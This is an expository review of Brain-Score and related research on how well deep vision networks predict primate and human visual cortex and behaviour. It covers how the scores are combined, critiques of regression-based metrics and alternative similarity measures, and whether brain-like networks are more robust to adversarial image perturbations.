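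In 2020 Brain-Score had six scored benchmarks and 23 more in preparation. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, counted 51 and analysed data on up to 241 models. Many of the newer behavioural benchmarks measure error consistency, which is whether a model and people make mistakes on the same images, often corrupted photographs. An engineering group records properties such as ImageNet accuracy and doesn't count towards the ranking. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes the same basic layout, with separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT, a neural score, a behavioural score, and an average over both.

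### Submitting a model, and what stays private

In 2020, Schrimpf and colleagues set three conditions for entering a model in Brain-Score. The model must take pixels as input, consist of artificial neurons with its parts explicitly matched to brain areas, and be able to attempt the tasks that the human or monkey subjects performed. Most image classifiers don't come in this form, so the platform supplies software that wraps networks written in standard libraries such as PyTorch. The submitter uploads the wrapped model through the website, which runs the benchmarks and returns a score for each.

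Researchers can also run the public benchmarks on their own computers but can get scores on the full set only through the website, according to Brain-Score's instructions. Some laboratories contribute recordings on condition that nobody outside the platform sees them, but the platform still scores models on these private benchmarks.

Keeping data private also makes it harder to tune a model to the test. Schrimpf and colleagues worried that successive models might come to fit the benchmarks rather than the brain, as has happened with other machine learning leaderboards. They proposed limiting how often a submitter could see new scores (once a week, for example) and continually adding new benchmarks. Gokce and Schrimpf later found that public and private scores were almost perfectly correlated for models they had trained themselves. This is good evidence that the public scores are sound for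 ordinary classifiers, but weaker evidence that they are sound for models designed to score well.

### The first rankings and CORnet-S

DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 ranked as the most brain-like of the networks Schrimpf and colleagues tested in 2018. DenseNet-169 and ResNet-101 are very deep image classifiers from mainstream computer vision. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had higher Brain-Scores, but the link weakened once accuracy reached about 70%. Some small networks also had higher Brain-Scores than many of the best classifiers.

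A year later, Kubilius and colleagues found that accuracy and Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.90 among models below 70% accuracy, but no significant correlation above 70%. PNASNet was the most accurate classifier in their comparison, at 82.9%, but ranked 13th on Brain-Score.

CORnet-S was an attempt to do better by using the score to guide its design. It has four blocks, one each for V1, V2, V4 and IT, followed by a linear classifier. The V1 block is an ordinary stack of convolutions and pooling that shrinks the image. The other three are recurrent. Each takes its own output as its next input, so the same weights process the signal twice in the V2 and IT blocks and four times in the V4 block. This makes the network much shallower than its competitors, with 15 layers on the longest direct path, and it still reached 73.1% on ImageNet.

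CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score at the time, 0.471, which was the mean of its scores for V4, IT, behaviour and object solution times. It scored 0.25 on solution times, where every one-way network scored zero, and this added about 0.06 to its Brain-Score. Kubilius and colleagues describe CORnet-S only as "one of the top models" when the solution-time benchmark is left out.

They also varied the design to see which features mattered. Having at least a few steps of recurrence mattered most for Brain-Score, even with the timing benchmark left out. A skip connection, which lets a signal bypass part of a block, also helped, though that idea came from engineering rather than anatomy. Adding a fifth area brought no improvement. All the variants used the same training settings, so some might have done better with different ones.

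Kubilius and colleagues tried hundreds of architectures before arriving at CORnet-S. They stopped training it when its Brain-Score peaked, although further training raised its ImageNet accuracy to 74.4%. Selecting from so many candidates can favour a model that fits quirks of the particular recordings. The team also tested whether Brain-Score carries over to new data. IT scores on the original recordings correlated at 0.87 with scores for new monkeys viewing the same images, and at 0.57 with scores for new monkeys viewing photographs. But they left CORnet-S out of those tests, so the results support the benchmark more than they support CORnet-S's place on it. The lower correlation for photographs suggests that the choice of images substantially affects the ranking.

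### Do more accurate networks predict IT worse?

By 2023 image classifiers had become far more accurate, and Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) argued in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the link between accuracy and IT predictivity had reversed. They took the scores of 104 networks on three IT datasets from the Brain-Score website. On all three, the networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy predicted IT less well than some less accurate ones.

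They then repeated the comparison with 135 networks and a different kind of recording. Two monkeys each viewed 14 colour photographs, with each photograph shown in many positions (256 for one monkey and 49 for the other). This gave a map of which parts of each photograph made the neurons fire. The researchers cut each network's activity into matching patches, fitted the usual linear mapping on some photographs, and predicted the map for a photograph left out of the fit.

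Again, the best achievable prediction fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. Networks trained without labels, or trained to resist adversarial attacks, showed the same trade-off. A possible reason is that, in the maps, the neurons responded to faces, some other objects, and context that goes with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

Linsley and colleagues' remedy is the neural harmonizer. Despite its name, it uses no neural recordings. It relies on ClickMe, an online game that yields maps of the image regions people find informative for recognising an object, and it adds a penalty when the network relies on different regions:

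$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| \big[z(P_i(g(f_\theta, x)))\big]^+ - \big[z(P_i(\phi))\big]^+ \Big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f_\theta, x, y) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here *g* is the network's importance map for image *x*, computed from how strongly its output changes with each pixel, and φ is the human map. *P*ᵢ produces a blurred, reduced copy of a map at scale *i*, so the two maps must match in broad regions as well as in details. The function *z* rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, leaving only regions of above-average importance. The last two terms are the ordinary classification loss and a penalty on large weights. About 200,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million images had human maps, and the network trained on the rest with the classification loss alone.

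In both monkeys, six harmonized networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best conventional network, but they explained only 50–60% of the variance. The same architectures did worse without the human maps, which is evidence that the features a network learns matter more for predicting IT than the details of its architecture.

The evidence for a decline is weaker. The new recordings came from regions that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no face category, which might explain the decline, although the older Brain-Score data showed the same trend. In the same study, a small ConvNeXt network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons about as well as a very large ResNet with 84.9%, which suggests a plateau. Other studies still find a positive relationship. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and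 brain alignment across vision models.

### What larger models and more data add

Comparing networks taken from the internet makes it hard to tell why one scores higher than another, because they differ in size, architecture and training data all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf therefore trained over 600 networks themselves. They used several families of architecture and subsets of two image collections, ImageNet and EcoSet, ranging from one image per category to the full set. They then fitted curves relating scores to *C*, the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

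$$S_{neural} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{behaviour} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

The average neural score levels off at 0.48, however much computation goes into training. The behavioural score has no such limit below 1, but each tenfold increase in computation closes only about 13% of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

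Extra training data helped more than extra parameters. For a compute budget *C*, the best overall neural and behavioural scores are estimated to come from increasing the number of training samples as *C*⁰·⁷ and the number of parameters only as *C*⁰·³. The kind of image also mattered, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the scores. Behavioural scores gained most from scale, followed by those for IT, V4, V2 and V1. The early visual areas gained less partly because convolutional networks already predict them fairly well before any training.

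Architecture made a large difference when data were scarce. CORnet-S scored well after training on few images, while vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to relate them, started low. With enough data, the families plateaued at similar scores. CORnet-S's recurrence therefore seems to help a network reach the plateau with less training, but not to raise it.

Gokce and Schrimpf found the same levelling-off with SimCLR, a self-supervised method in which a network learns from images without labels. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the comparison to eight datasets, covering macaque recordings and human fMRI, EEG and MEG (the last two measure electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head). It included much larger public models, among them DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from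 unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. These models reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data. Video models may do better in some brain areas. Gokce and colleagues cite earlier work in which video models outperformed image models, particularly in areas that respond to motion. But on fMRI responses to video clips, Höfling and colleagues found that very different vision models appeared equally well aligned with the brain.

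In the 2026 results, more accurate networks still predicted the brain better when averaged over datasets and brain areas, but the differences among the most accurate were small. The large public models, which were not used to fit the curves, followed the predicted plateau. Linsley and colleagues looked only at IT, so a decline there could disappear in a broader average. Together, the studies support a plateau more strongly than a general decline, and they all indicate that better classification no longer improves neural predictivity much.

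The largest gains came instead from using more images to fit the mapping from network to brain. Scores rose steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, while the network stayed the same. A model can therefore score higher on a newer, larger dataset without being any more like the brain.

### How the average favours behaviour

The overall ranking depends on how Brain-Score combines its parts. In 2020, Schrimpf and colleagues gave every benchmark equal weight because any other choice seemed arbitrary. By 2024 the overall score was the plain average of a model's neural score and its behavioural score. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural scores accounted for 95.25% of the variance in the overall score and neural scores for only 33.33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the two scores are correlated.)

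The imbalance arises because models differ much more in behaviour than in neural predictivity. Suppose one model scores 0.50 on neural data and 0.30 on behaviour, while another scores 0.40 and 0.60. The second wins easily, 0.50 to 0.40, although a lead of 0.10 on the neural data may be exceptional and a lead of 0.30 on behaviour may be common. If the two percentages are squared correlations, they also determine the ratio of the variances:

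$$\frac{\sigma^2_{neural}}{\sigma^2_{behaviour}} = \frac{1 - 0.9525}{1 - 0.3333} \approx 0.07$$

The standard deviation of the behavioural scores is then nearly four times that of the neural scores.

In 2024, a convolutional vision transformer and a version of ResNeXt, a large convolutional network, held the first two places on the leaderboard, but they ranked 71st and 75th by neural score alone. The overall ranking mostly reflects behaviour, so testing whether neural predictivity correlates with robustness requires the separate neural scores.

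Ahlert and colleagues compared two alternatives to the plain average. One is to standardise each score before averaging, by subtracting the mean over models and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts both scores on the same scale, but a model's result then changes whenever somebody submits another model. Behaviour also still dominated the average, because a few models had extreme neural scores, which inflated the standard deviation and left the other models' neural scores close together. The new ranking was close to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

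The other alternative is to rank the models on every metric separately and average the ranks. A model then needs consistent results to place high, and the spread of the raw scores no longer matters. The drawback is that a trivial lead counts as much as a large one if both are worth one place. This ranking correlated with the original at only 0.47, which means that many models moved a long way, although Ahlert and colleagues call the changes in order "not 'dramatic'".

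The metrics correlate only weakly with one another, and no method of averaging can change that. Across 80 models with complete results on 69 metrics, some of them from outside Brain-Score, the average correlation between metrics was 0.198. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that similarity to human vision probably has several dimensions. They also suggest that one might discount a high IT score when a model does badly on V1 and V2, since the model may produce IT-like responses in a different way than the brain does.

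Even on a single type of metric, the order of the leading models can be uncertain. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) estimated confidence intervals for the error-consistency scores on Brain-Score. A vision transformer trained with CLIP ranked first, but the intervals for the other nine models in the top ten overlapped so much that any of them could have ranked second.

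## What a high score shows about a model and what it leaves open

A high neural predictivity score shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations tracks the recorded responses to new images of the same general kind as those used in the fit. People usually want to draw the broader conclusion that the network represents images the way the brain does, and the hope that brain-like networks will be safer depends on that conclusion. But a network could carry the same information as IT about ordinary photographs and still react quite differently when someone alters them.

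A high score shows that a network predicts neural responses well. To conclude that the network also represents images as the visual cortex does, we have to assume that a network with different representations would predict those responses less well. Most critiques of the score challenge this assumption.

### Different networks, similar scores

If the premise were true, very different networks should get different scores. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine ImageNet classifiers with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. They used RSA to compare the networks with fMRI responses from the IT cortex of 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, objects and places.

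Untrained networks with their original features accounted for about 12% of the explainable variance. Either training the networks or reweighting their features to fit the brain data raised this to about 20%, and doing both raised it to 48%. After both steps, the difference in fit between any two of the nine networks was within the range of variation between people. Before the reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs had differed by more than that. Neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy was significantly related to the fit. The same networks also predicted V1 about equally well, with more weight on their earlier layers.

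Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' shared structure, a deep hierarchy of local nonlinear filters, matters more than their differences. A high score is therefore decent evidence for the whole family of networks but poor evidence for any one of them. However, a test with 62 images is weak, and the researchers claim only that these images and recordings revealed no clear discrepancies.

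Schrimpf and colleagues address ties of this sort with integrative benchmarking, which scores models on many experiments at once, because two networks that tie on one dataset may score differently on another. This is sensible, but Gokce and colleagues found a plateau across eight datasets, which suggests that the approach has not separated the leading models much so far.

Cao and Yamins (2024) also give a theoretical reason to expect networks and brains to converge, which they call the contravariance principle. Hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so systems that solve a hard enough task should end up resembling each other. Höfling and colleagues suspect that the convergence so far is mostly in general-purpose features. Natural images have strong statistical regularities, and any good visual system will pick these up, whatever it then does with them. That would explain why very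 different networks get moderate scores and why the scores level off.

### Comparing models with a second brain

Ties between models would matter less if every one of them resembled a brain as closely as another brain does. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* makes this the standard of success, for behaviour as well as for internal activity. The researcher picks a similarity measure *M*, corrects it for noise, and computes two sets of scores:

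$$\Delta_{organism} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{model} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

Here *X*ᵢ holds the responses of animal or person *i*, and *X*ₘ holds the model's activations for the same images. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model is, on average, no farther from the animals than they are from each other.

By this standard, models have come close in several places. They reach about 90% of the score between animals in macaque IT and nearly as much in mouse visual cortex. On the macaque recordings behind Brain-Score's original IT benchmark, a fairly ordinary one-way network does so well that *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* sees little room left for improvement and calls for new, harder benchmarks instead of further small gains. In other areas, such as the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex,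 the best models still fall far short of the score between animals.

The statistical half of the test is weak when there are few animals, because a non-significant difference then means little. Many of the macaque datasets come from two monkeys, which gives two scores in each set. An exact rank-sum test of two values against two can't produce a two-sided *p*-value below 1/3, so no model could fail this half of the test, however bad it was, and the result would depend only on the comparison of averages.

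The result also depends on *M*. Höfling and colleagues applied the standard to 47 image and video models, using fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. Under linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual area, but under RSA they did not. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models trained without labels, scored highest. Two CLIP networks and a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes were also among the best, though they share little with V-JEPA 2 in architecture, data or training objective.

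A network can predict a person's brain responses better than another person's brain can, partly because fMRI responses contain measurement noise and a network's activations do not. When Höfling and colleagues averaged nine people's responses to predict the tenth person's, the reference score was substantially higher than when they used one person's responses to predict another's. A model that passes the pairwise test may therefore still fall well short of the higher reference score.

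To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues looked at how each brain area relates to all the others. Activity in V1 is closely related to activity in V2 and less so to activity in areas that respond to faces. A good model of V1 should show the same profile, and should therefore do *badly* at predicting the face areas. The researchers compared one person's V1 with every visual area of another person, which gives a list of scores called V1's alignment pattern. They made the same kind of list for the model layer that best matched V1, and correlated the two lists:

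$$\rho\Big(\big[M(\mathrm{V1}_p, R_1), \dots, M(\mathrm{V1}_p, R_N)\big],\; \big[M(L, R_1), \dots, M(L, R_N)\big]\Big)$$

Here V1ₚ is the first person's V1, *L* is the model layer, and *R*₁ to *R*_N are the other person's visual areas. Some invented numbers show how the test can break a tie.

| Source of the prediction | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
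| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.37 |

Both models score 0.8 on V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. Model B predicts everything roughly equally well, which suggests that its layer is a rich mixture of features and doesn't resemble V1 in particular.

In the real data, the patterns were stable from person to person and distinct for each area. For several areas they also resembled the anatomical connections measured in 1,065 other people. No model matched people's patterns as closely as those patterns matched each other. The V-JEPA models, which had the highest ordinary scores, matched the patterns of most areas poorly. Under linear prediction they behaved much like Model B, predicting V1 and higher areas about equally well. Requiring a good pattern match as well as a good score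 sharply reduced the number of candidate models for most areas.

The result comes from one fMRI dataset, and the main pattern analysis used RSA because linear prediction had already saturated. The finding still makes it hard to defend the premise that a network unlike the brain would score badly. Höfling and colleagues suggest distinguishing between using a network to predict brain responses, for which a high score is enough, and using it to explain how visual cortex works, which requires more than a high score.

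### What a flexible mapping can hide

Unlike networks can tie partly because regression finds the most favourable weighted sum for each of them. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out what the resulting error depends on. Their theory splits a layer's activity over a set of images into independent patterns, where pattern *i* accounts for an amount λᵢ of the variation. After a ridge regression on *p* images, the share of the neural responses that the prediction misses is

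$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i, \qquad E_i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + p\lambda_i}\right)^{2}$$

*W*ᵢ is the share of the neural variance that follows pattern *i*, and *E*ᵢ measures how much of that share the fit still misses. The other two quantities depend on all the λs together and on the ridge penalty α:

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{p\lambda_i^2}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

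Regression can learn a layer's dominant patterns from few images but needs many to learn its minor ones. A network therefore predicts neurons well if they mostly follow the patterns that dominate its own activity. For the same reason, two networks can swap places in a ranking when the researcher fits the mapping with more images.

The total error doesn't reveal where the error lies. Suppose one network misses 0.1 of the neural variance on each of four patterns, and another misses 0.4 on a single pattern. Both have an error of 0.4, although the first is slightly wrong about many things and the second is badly wrong about one. Canatar and colleagues describe the difference with a radius *R*, the overall size of the error terms, and a dimension *D*, the number of patterns over which they are spread:

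$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (W_iE_i)^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_iE_i\big)^2}{\sum_i (W_iE_i)^2}, \qquad E = R\sqrt{D}$$

The first network has *R* = 0.2 and *D* = 4, and the second has *R* = 0.4 and *D* = 1. Among 516 layers from 32 real networks, layers with similar errors also differed in *R* and *D*, though less than the researchers had expected.

A related worry is that a layer might score well simply because its activity is high-dimensional. The usual measure is effective dimensionality, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which roughly counts the patterns that carry substantial variation. With more such patterns to combine, the regression is more likely to fit a neuron's responses, whatever the layer uses those patterns for. According to Canatar and colleagues, Elmoznino and Bonner (2022) found that networks with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict visual cortex better.

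Canatar and colleagues did not find a clear relationship in their own recordings. Their theory suggests this is because the error depends on the *W*s as well as the λs. To separate the two, they calculated the error for hybrids that combined the λs of a trained ResNet-50 with the *W*s of an untrained one, and vice versa. On IT, the hybrid with the trained network's *W*s had the lower error. Training evidently helps by aligning the network's patterns better with those of the neurons, rather than by adding more patterns. At least for IT, then, a good score reflects some real correspondence between the model and the brain, although it doesn't show which one.

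Nakamura and colleagues looked at the same problem from the brain's side, with fMRI responses in V1 to V4 from eight people who had each seen 515 photographs at least three times. They split the repeats in half and predicted one half from the other. This identified the dimensions of the response, meaning patterns across voxels, that recur reliably when the same person sees the same photographs again. They then measured how far each dimension appears in the responses predicted from a network:

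$$\mathrm{coverage}_j = \|Q^\top u_j\|^2$$

Here *u*ⱼ is one reliable dimension, and the columns of *Q* span all the response patterns the network can predict. Coverage is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along that dimension and 0 if they can't vary along it at all. As a human reference, the researchers also made predictions from other people's brains. These predictions covered 96% of the most reliable dimension and 87% of the first ten, weighted by reliability.

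In 29 cases, a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture predicted a brain area almost equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other, which an ordinary benchmark would treat as a tie. In 23 of these ties, coverage differed by more than it did in 90% of comparable ties between two human brains, and in 21 of those 23 the trained network recovered more. An average over voxels can hide this difference because a network's gains on one dimension can offset its losses on another. The study covers only early and intermediate areas, so ties in IT might look different. Nakamura and colleagues also point out that even full recovery would be evidence about only one area and one dataset, and wouldn't show that the whole network is brain-like.

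### Decision variable correlation

A network might also match neurons' responses to many properties of an image but use different evidence to decide what the image shows. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) introduces a measure based only on the activity relevant to a decision.

To compare a monkey's neurons with a network on images of cars and planes, the researcher compresses the neurons' activity to 25 principal components and finds the weighted sum that best separates the cars from the planes. This gives each image a number, its decision variable, which measures how strongly the activity favours "plane" over "car". The researcher does the same for the network and correlates the two sets of numbers separately within the cars and within the planes, since otherwise any two systems that could tell cars from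 planes would correlate. A high value means that the cars that produce the most plane-like activity in the monkey's neurons also do so in the network. The final score is the average over all pairs of categories.

To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each system's neurons or units into two halves, compute decision variables from each half, and divide the agreement between systems by the agreement within them:

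$$\rho = \frac{\big[r(A_1,B_1)\,r(A_1,B_2)\,r(A_2,B_1)\,r(A_2,B_2)\big]^{1/4}}{\big[r(A_1,A_2)\,r(B_1,B_2)\big]^{1/2}}$$

They used V4 and IT recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories.

| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
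| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The standard networks matched the monkeys about half as well as the monkeys matched each other. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70).

These are essentially the recordings that *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* describes as nearly saturated under regression, so the two measures give almost opposite results on the same neurons. Regression fits a separate weighted sum to each neuron and counts everything the network predicts, which in these images includes the effects of the object's position, size and pose. Decision variable correlation fits each system to the categories rather than to the other system, and it ignores everything that doesn't help with the decision. A network can evidently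 contain most of the information that IT neurons carry and still differ from them in which cars it ranks as most like planes.

The result for adversarially trained networks matters for safety. These networks resist attack far better than standard ones, but they came no closer to monkey V4 and IT, even though people have suggested that their features are more like those of human vision. They instead converged on a solution of their own that was similar across architectures. Using regression, Canatar and colleagues also found little difference between a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in predicting V2, V4 and IT, although the early layers of the robust network predicted V1 better. A network can therefore become much more robust without becoming more like the later ventral stream, at least by these two measures.

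Some earlier studies of error consistency reported that networks agree with one another far more than people do, and hardly at all with people. Qian and colleagues trace part of this to differences in accuracy and to the way those studies converted ImageNet labels into broader categories, which gave the networks shared biases. Using simple linear readouts on the monkey data, they found an error consistency of 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between monkeys, and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. The gap between networks and brains is therefore smaller than the earlier studies suggested, but it remains.

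Two monkeys provide only one monkey-to-monkey comparison, so nobody knows how much the 0.57 would vary with other animals. The monkeys viewed the images passively, so the "decisions" come from the researchers' readout of the neurons, and the animals may use those neurons differently. The NeuroAI Turing Test allows any similarity measure, so decision variable correlation can count as one version of it, but "passes the test" then has no meaning unless researchers state which measure they used.

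### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Even when researchers use scores only to compare networks, the highest-scoring network may not be the one most like the brain. They can't check this with real brains, because nobody knows the right answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, therefore ran simulations in which one network stood in for the human subjects, and tested whether the usual method could identify it.

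They used human behaviour instead of neural recordings. In the THINGS odd-one-out task, people see three photographs of objects and choose the one that fits least well with the other two. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to about 4.5 million of these choices. If *X* holds a network's features for all the photographs and *W* is the fitted linear mapping, the similarities between photographs and the probability of choosing *a* from the triplet *a*, *b*, *c* are

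$$S = (XW)(XW)^\top, \qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

A photograph is likely to be the odd one out if the other two are similar. The researchers adjusted *T* until each network's choices were as variable as people's. They then generated artificial choices from one network, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked which one predicted new choices best. If the method is reliable, it should pick the network that generated the data.

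One test compared 20 networks on choices that one of them had generated. With a few thousand choices, the network that had generated them scored highest less than 20% of the time (guessing would give 5%). With 100,000 choices, a more typical size for an experiment, it scored highest less than 50% of the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80%. The mistakes were systematic. A CLIP network often scored highest on data that other networks had generated, and four of the 20 networks ranked third or worse on average on their own data.

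The fitted mapping seems to be the main cause. It pulls every network towards the human pattern of similarities, which erases much of the difference between them. The networks hardest to recover were those that the fitting had changed most and those whose fitted features had high effective dimensionality. Giving every network the same number of fitted weights didn't help. A more restricted mapping made the networks easier to tell apart, but they then predicted people's real choices less well.

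Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how large the problem is for neural data, because neural responses are continuous and come from many neurons at once, so the problem may be smaller. They cite an earlier test by Han and colleagues (2023), which used one network's noise-free activations in place of brain data. Linear regression identified most of the networks, but not all. But real recordings are noisy and the brain is never among the candidate models, so real comparisons are harder than either simulation.

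Avitan and Golan propose, among other remedies, choosing test images more carefully. Two networks that agree on most photographs may disagree sharply on a few, and an experiment built around those few can tell the networks apart with much less data. Some researchers even synthesise images for this purpose. Defenders of brain scores also call for harder benchmarks, and both sides seem to agree that more random photographs will not settle much.

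### Controlled experiments and untested abilities

Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, want models tested with controlled experiments. Brain benchmarks are correlational, and a network can predict a neuron's responses for the wrong reason whenever two properties of images tend to occur together. Photographs of boats usually contain water, so a network that responds to water can predict the responses of a neuron that responds to the shape of a boat. A controlled experiment would change one property at a time, for example by putting the boat on a road, and check whether the network and the neuron react in the same way. Brain-Score's original V4 and IT images already break the link between object and background, but they don't separate some other properties, such as an object's outline and its surface texture.

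Malhotra and Bowers (2024) argued that too much of networks' fit to IT comes from how they process backgrounds. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* replies that IT itself carries a lot of information beyond object category, so a network that predicts background-related responses may be getting something right about IT. It also treats controlled experiments as compatible with the test, since they amount to another choice of measure. The reply answers the objection that any use of the background counts against a network, but it doesn't establish that networks and IT use backgrounds in the same way. The trouble Djambazovska's networks had with incongruous scenes suggests there is some difference.

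A high score may also not carry over to abilities outside the benchmarks. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* tested this with 12 convolutional networks and 5,640 photographs of textures, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "blotchy". For each photograph, the researchers computed how strongly each pair of features in a layer occurred together across the image, a summary that works well for generating artificial textures. They then grouped the photographs by this summary and measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. The best network reached about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5.

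Networks with higher Brain-Scores did no better. The correlation was −0.17 for the neural score and −0.10 for the IT score, and none of the seven correlations was significant. Even the V2 score showed no positive relationship (−0.26), although the core V2 benchmark consists entirely of textures. With only 12 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the neural score runs from about −0.68 to 0.45, so a strong positive link is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

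## Whether higher-scoring models are harder to fool

If neural predictivity identified safer networks, the existing models with the highest scores should hold up best under attack. Early results supported this prediction. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) scored 30 ImageNet networks on how well they predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, then used PGD to attack the networks with very small perturbations. The correlation between V1 score and accuracy under attack was 0.85. The three networks with adversarial training had the highest V1 scores, but the correlation among the other 27 was still 0.73. General classification skill doesn't explain the link either, because dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

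### A survey of Brain-Score models

Hoak and colleagues found a much weaker link beyond V1. The first version of their study covered 118 models and 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. They ran AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbation limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, well below the usual 4/255. Larger perturbations push many models towards zero accuracy, which hides the differences between them. They averaged each model's scores within three groups (neural, behavioural and engineering) and fitted a straight line relating each average to robust accuracy.

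The neural average explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy. The behavioural average explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at the larger ones. A later workshop version, with 144 models and 105 benchmarks, reports lower figures.

| Average score | Variance explained at ε = 0.25/255 | At 0.5/255 | At 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% (not significant) |
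| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% (not significant) |

The *p*-values published with these figures imply that each fit used about 115 to 120 models rather than 144, perhaps because some models lacked scores. The later version therefore did not use many more models than the first.

Explaining 13% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.36. If both measures were normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models would be the more robust one about 62% of the time:

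$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.36)}{\pi} \approx 0.62$$

At the largest budget in the later version, the figure is about 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Anyone who can compute a network's neural predictivity can also attack the network directly, so such a weak indicator is little help in choosing between existing models.

The smallest budget equals the ℓ∞ budget Dapello and colleagues used (written as 1/1020), so attack size doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. More likely reasons are the wider range of models, the stronger attack, and the averaging of V1 with other brain areas. Hoak and colleagues also excluded seven networks with a simulated V1 at the front, because masked or altered gradients kept AutoAttack from running on them properly.

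### Texture and shape

Averaging hides large differences between benchmarks. In the first version, the benchmarks that best predicted robustness included V1 and V2 responses to textures and tests of whether a model classifies by shape or by texture. In the later version, the best neural predictors were V4 and IT benchmarks at the smaller budgets and the V2 texture benchmark at the largest. fMRI benchmarks tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated positively with robustness at the smallest budget but negatively at larger ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied 17 robust classifiers and found no trend towards better agreement with people as robustness increased.

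Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust models rely more on shape and also process texture more as humans do. Both can be true because the findings come from different kinds of test. The V2 benchmark's images contain only textures, with no object to identify. The shape-or-texture tests use images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and record which cue determines the network's answer. A network could therefore respond to textures much as V2 does and still classify objects by shape. Another group of benchmarks also links robustness to human-like use of shape. People recognise a silhouette less well when its parts are rearranged, and at small budgets the models that lost accuracy in a similar way were more robust.

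*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that relying on shape makes a network robust. The most robust networks in that study relied on shape and texture about equally, and all had undergone adversarial training. The training may have caused both the robustness and the balance.

The link between robustness and predicting V2 well may also partly reflect the link between robustness and predicting V1 well. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) sorts the benchmark's 103 V2 neurons by how well a hand-built model of V1 explains them. For the most V1-like quarter, an adversarially trained network was one of two models that predicted responses significantly better than all the others, including the V1 model.

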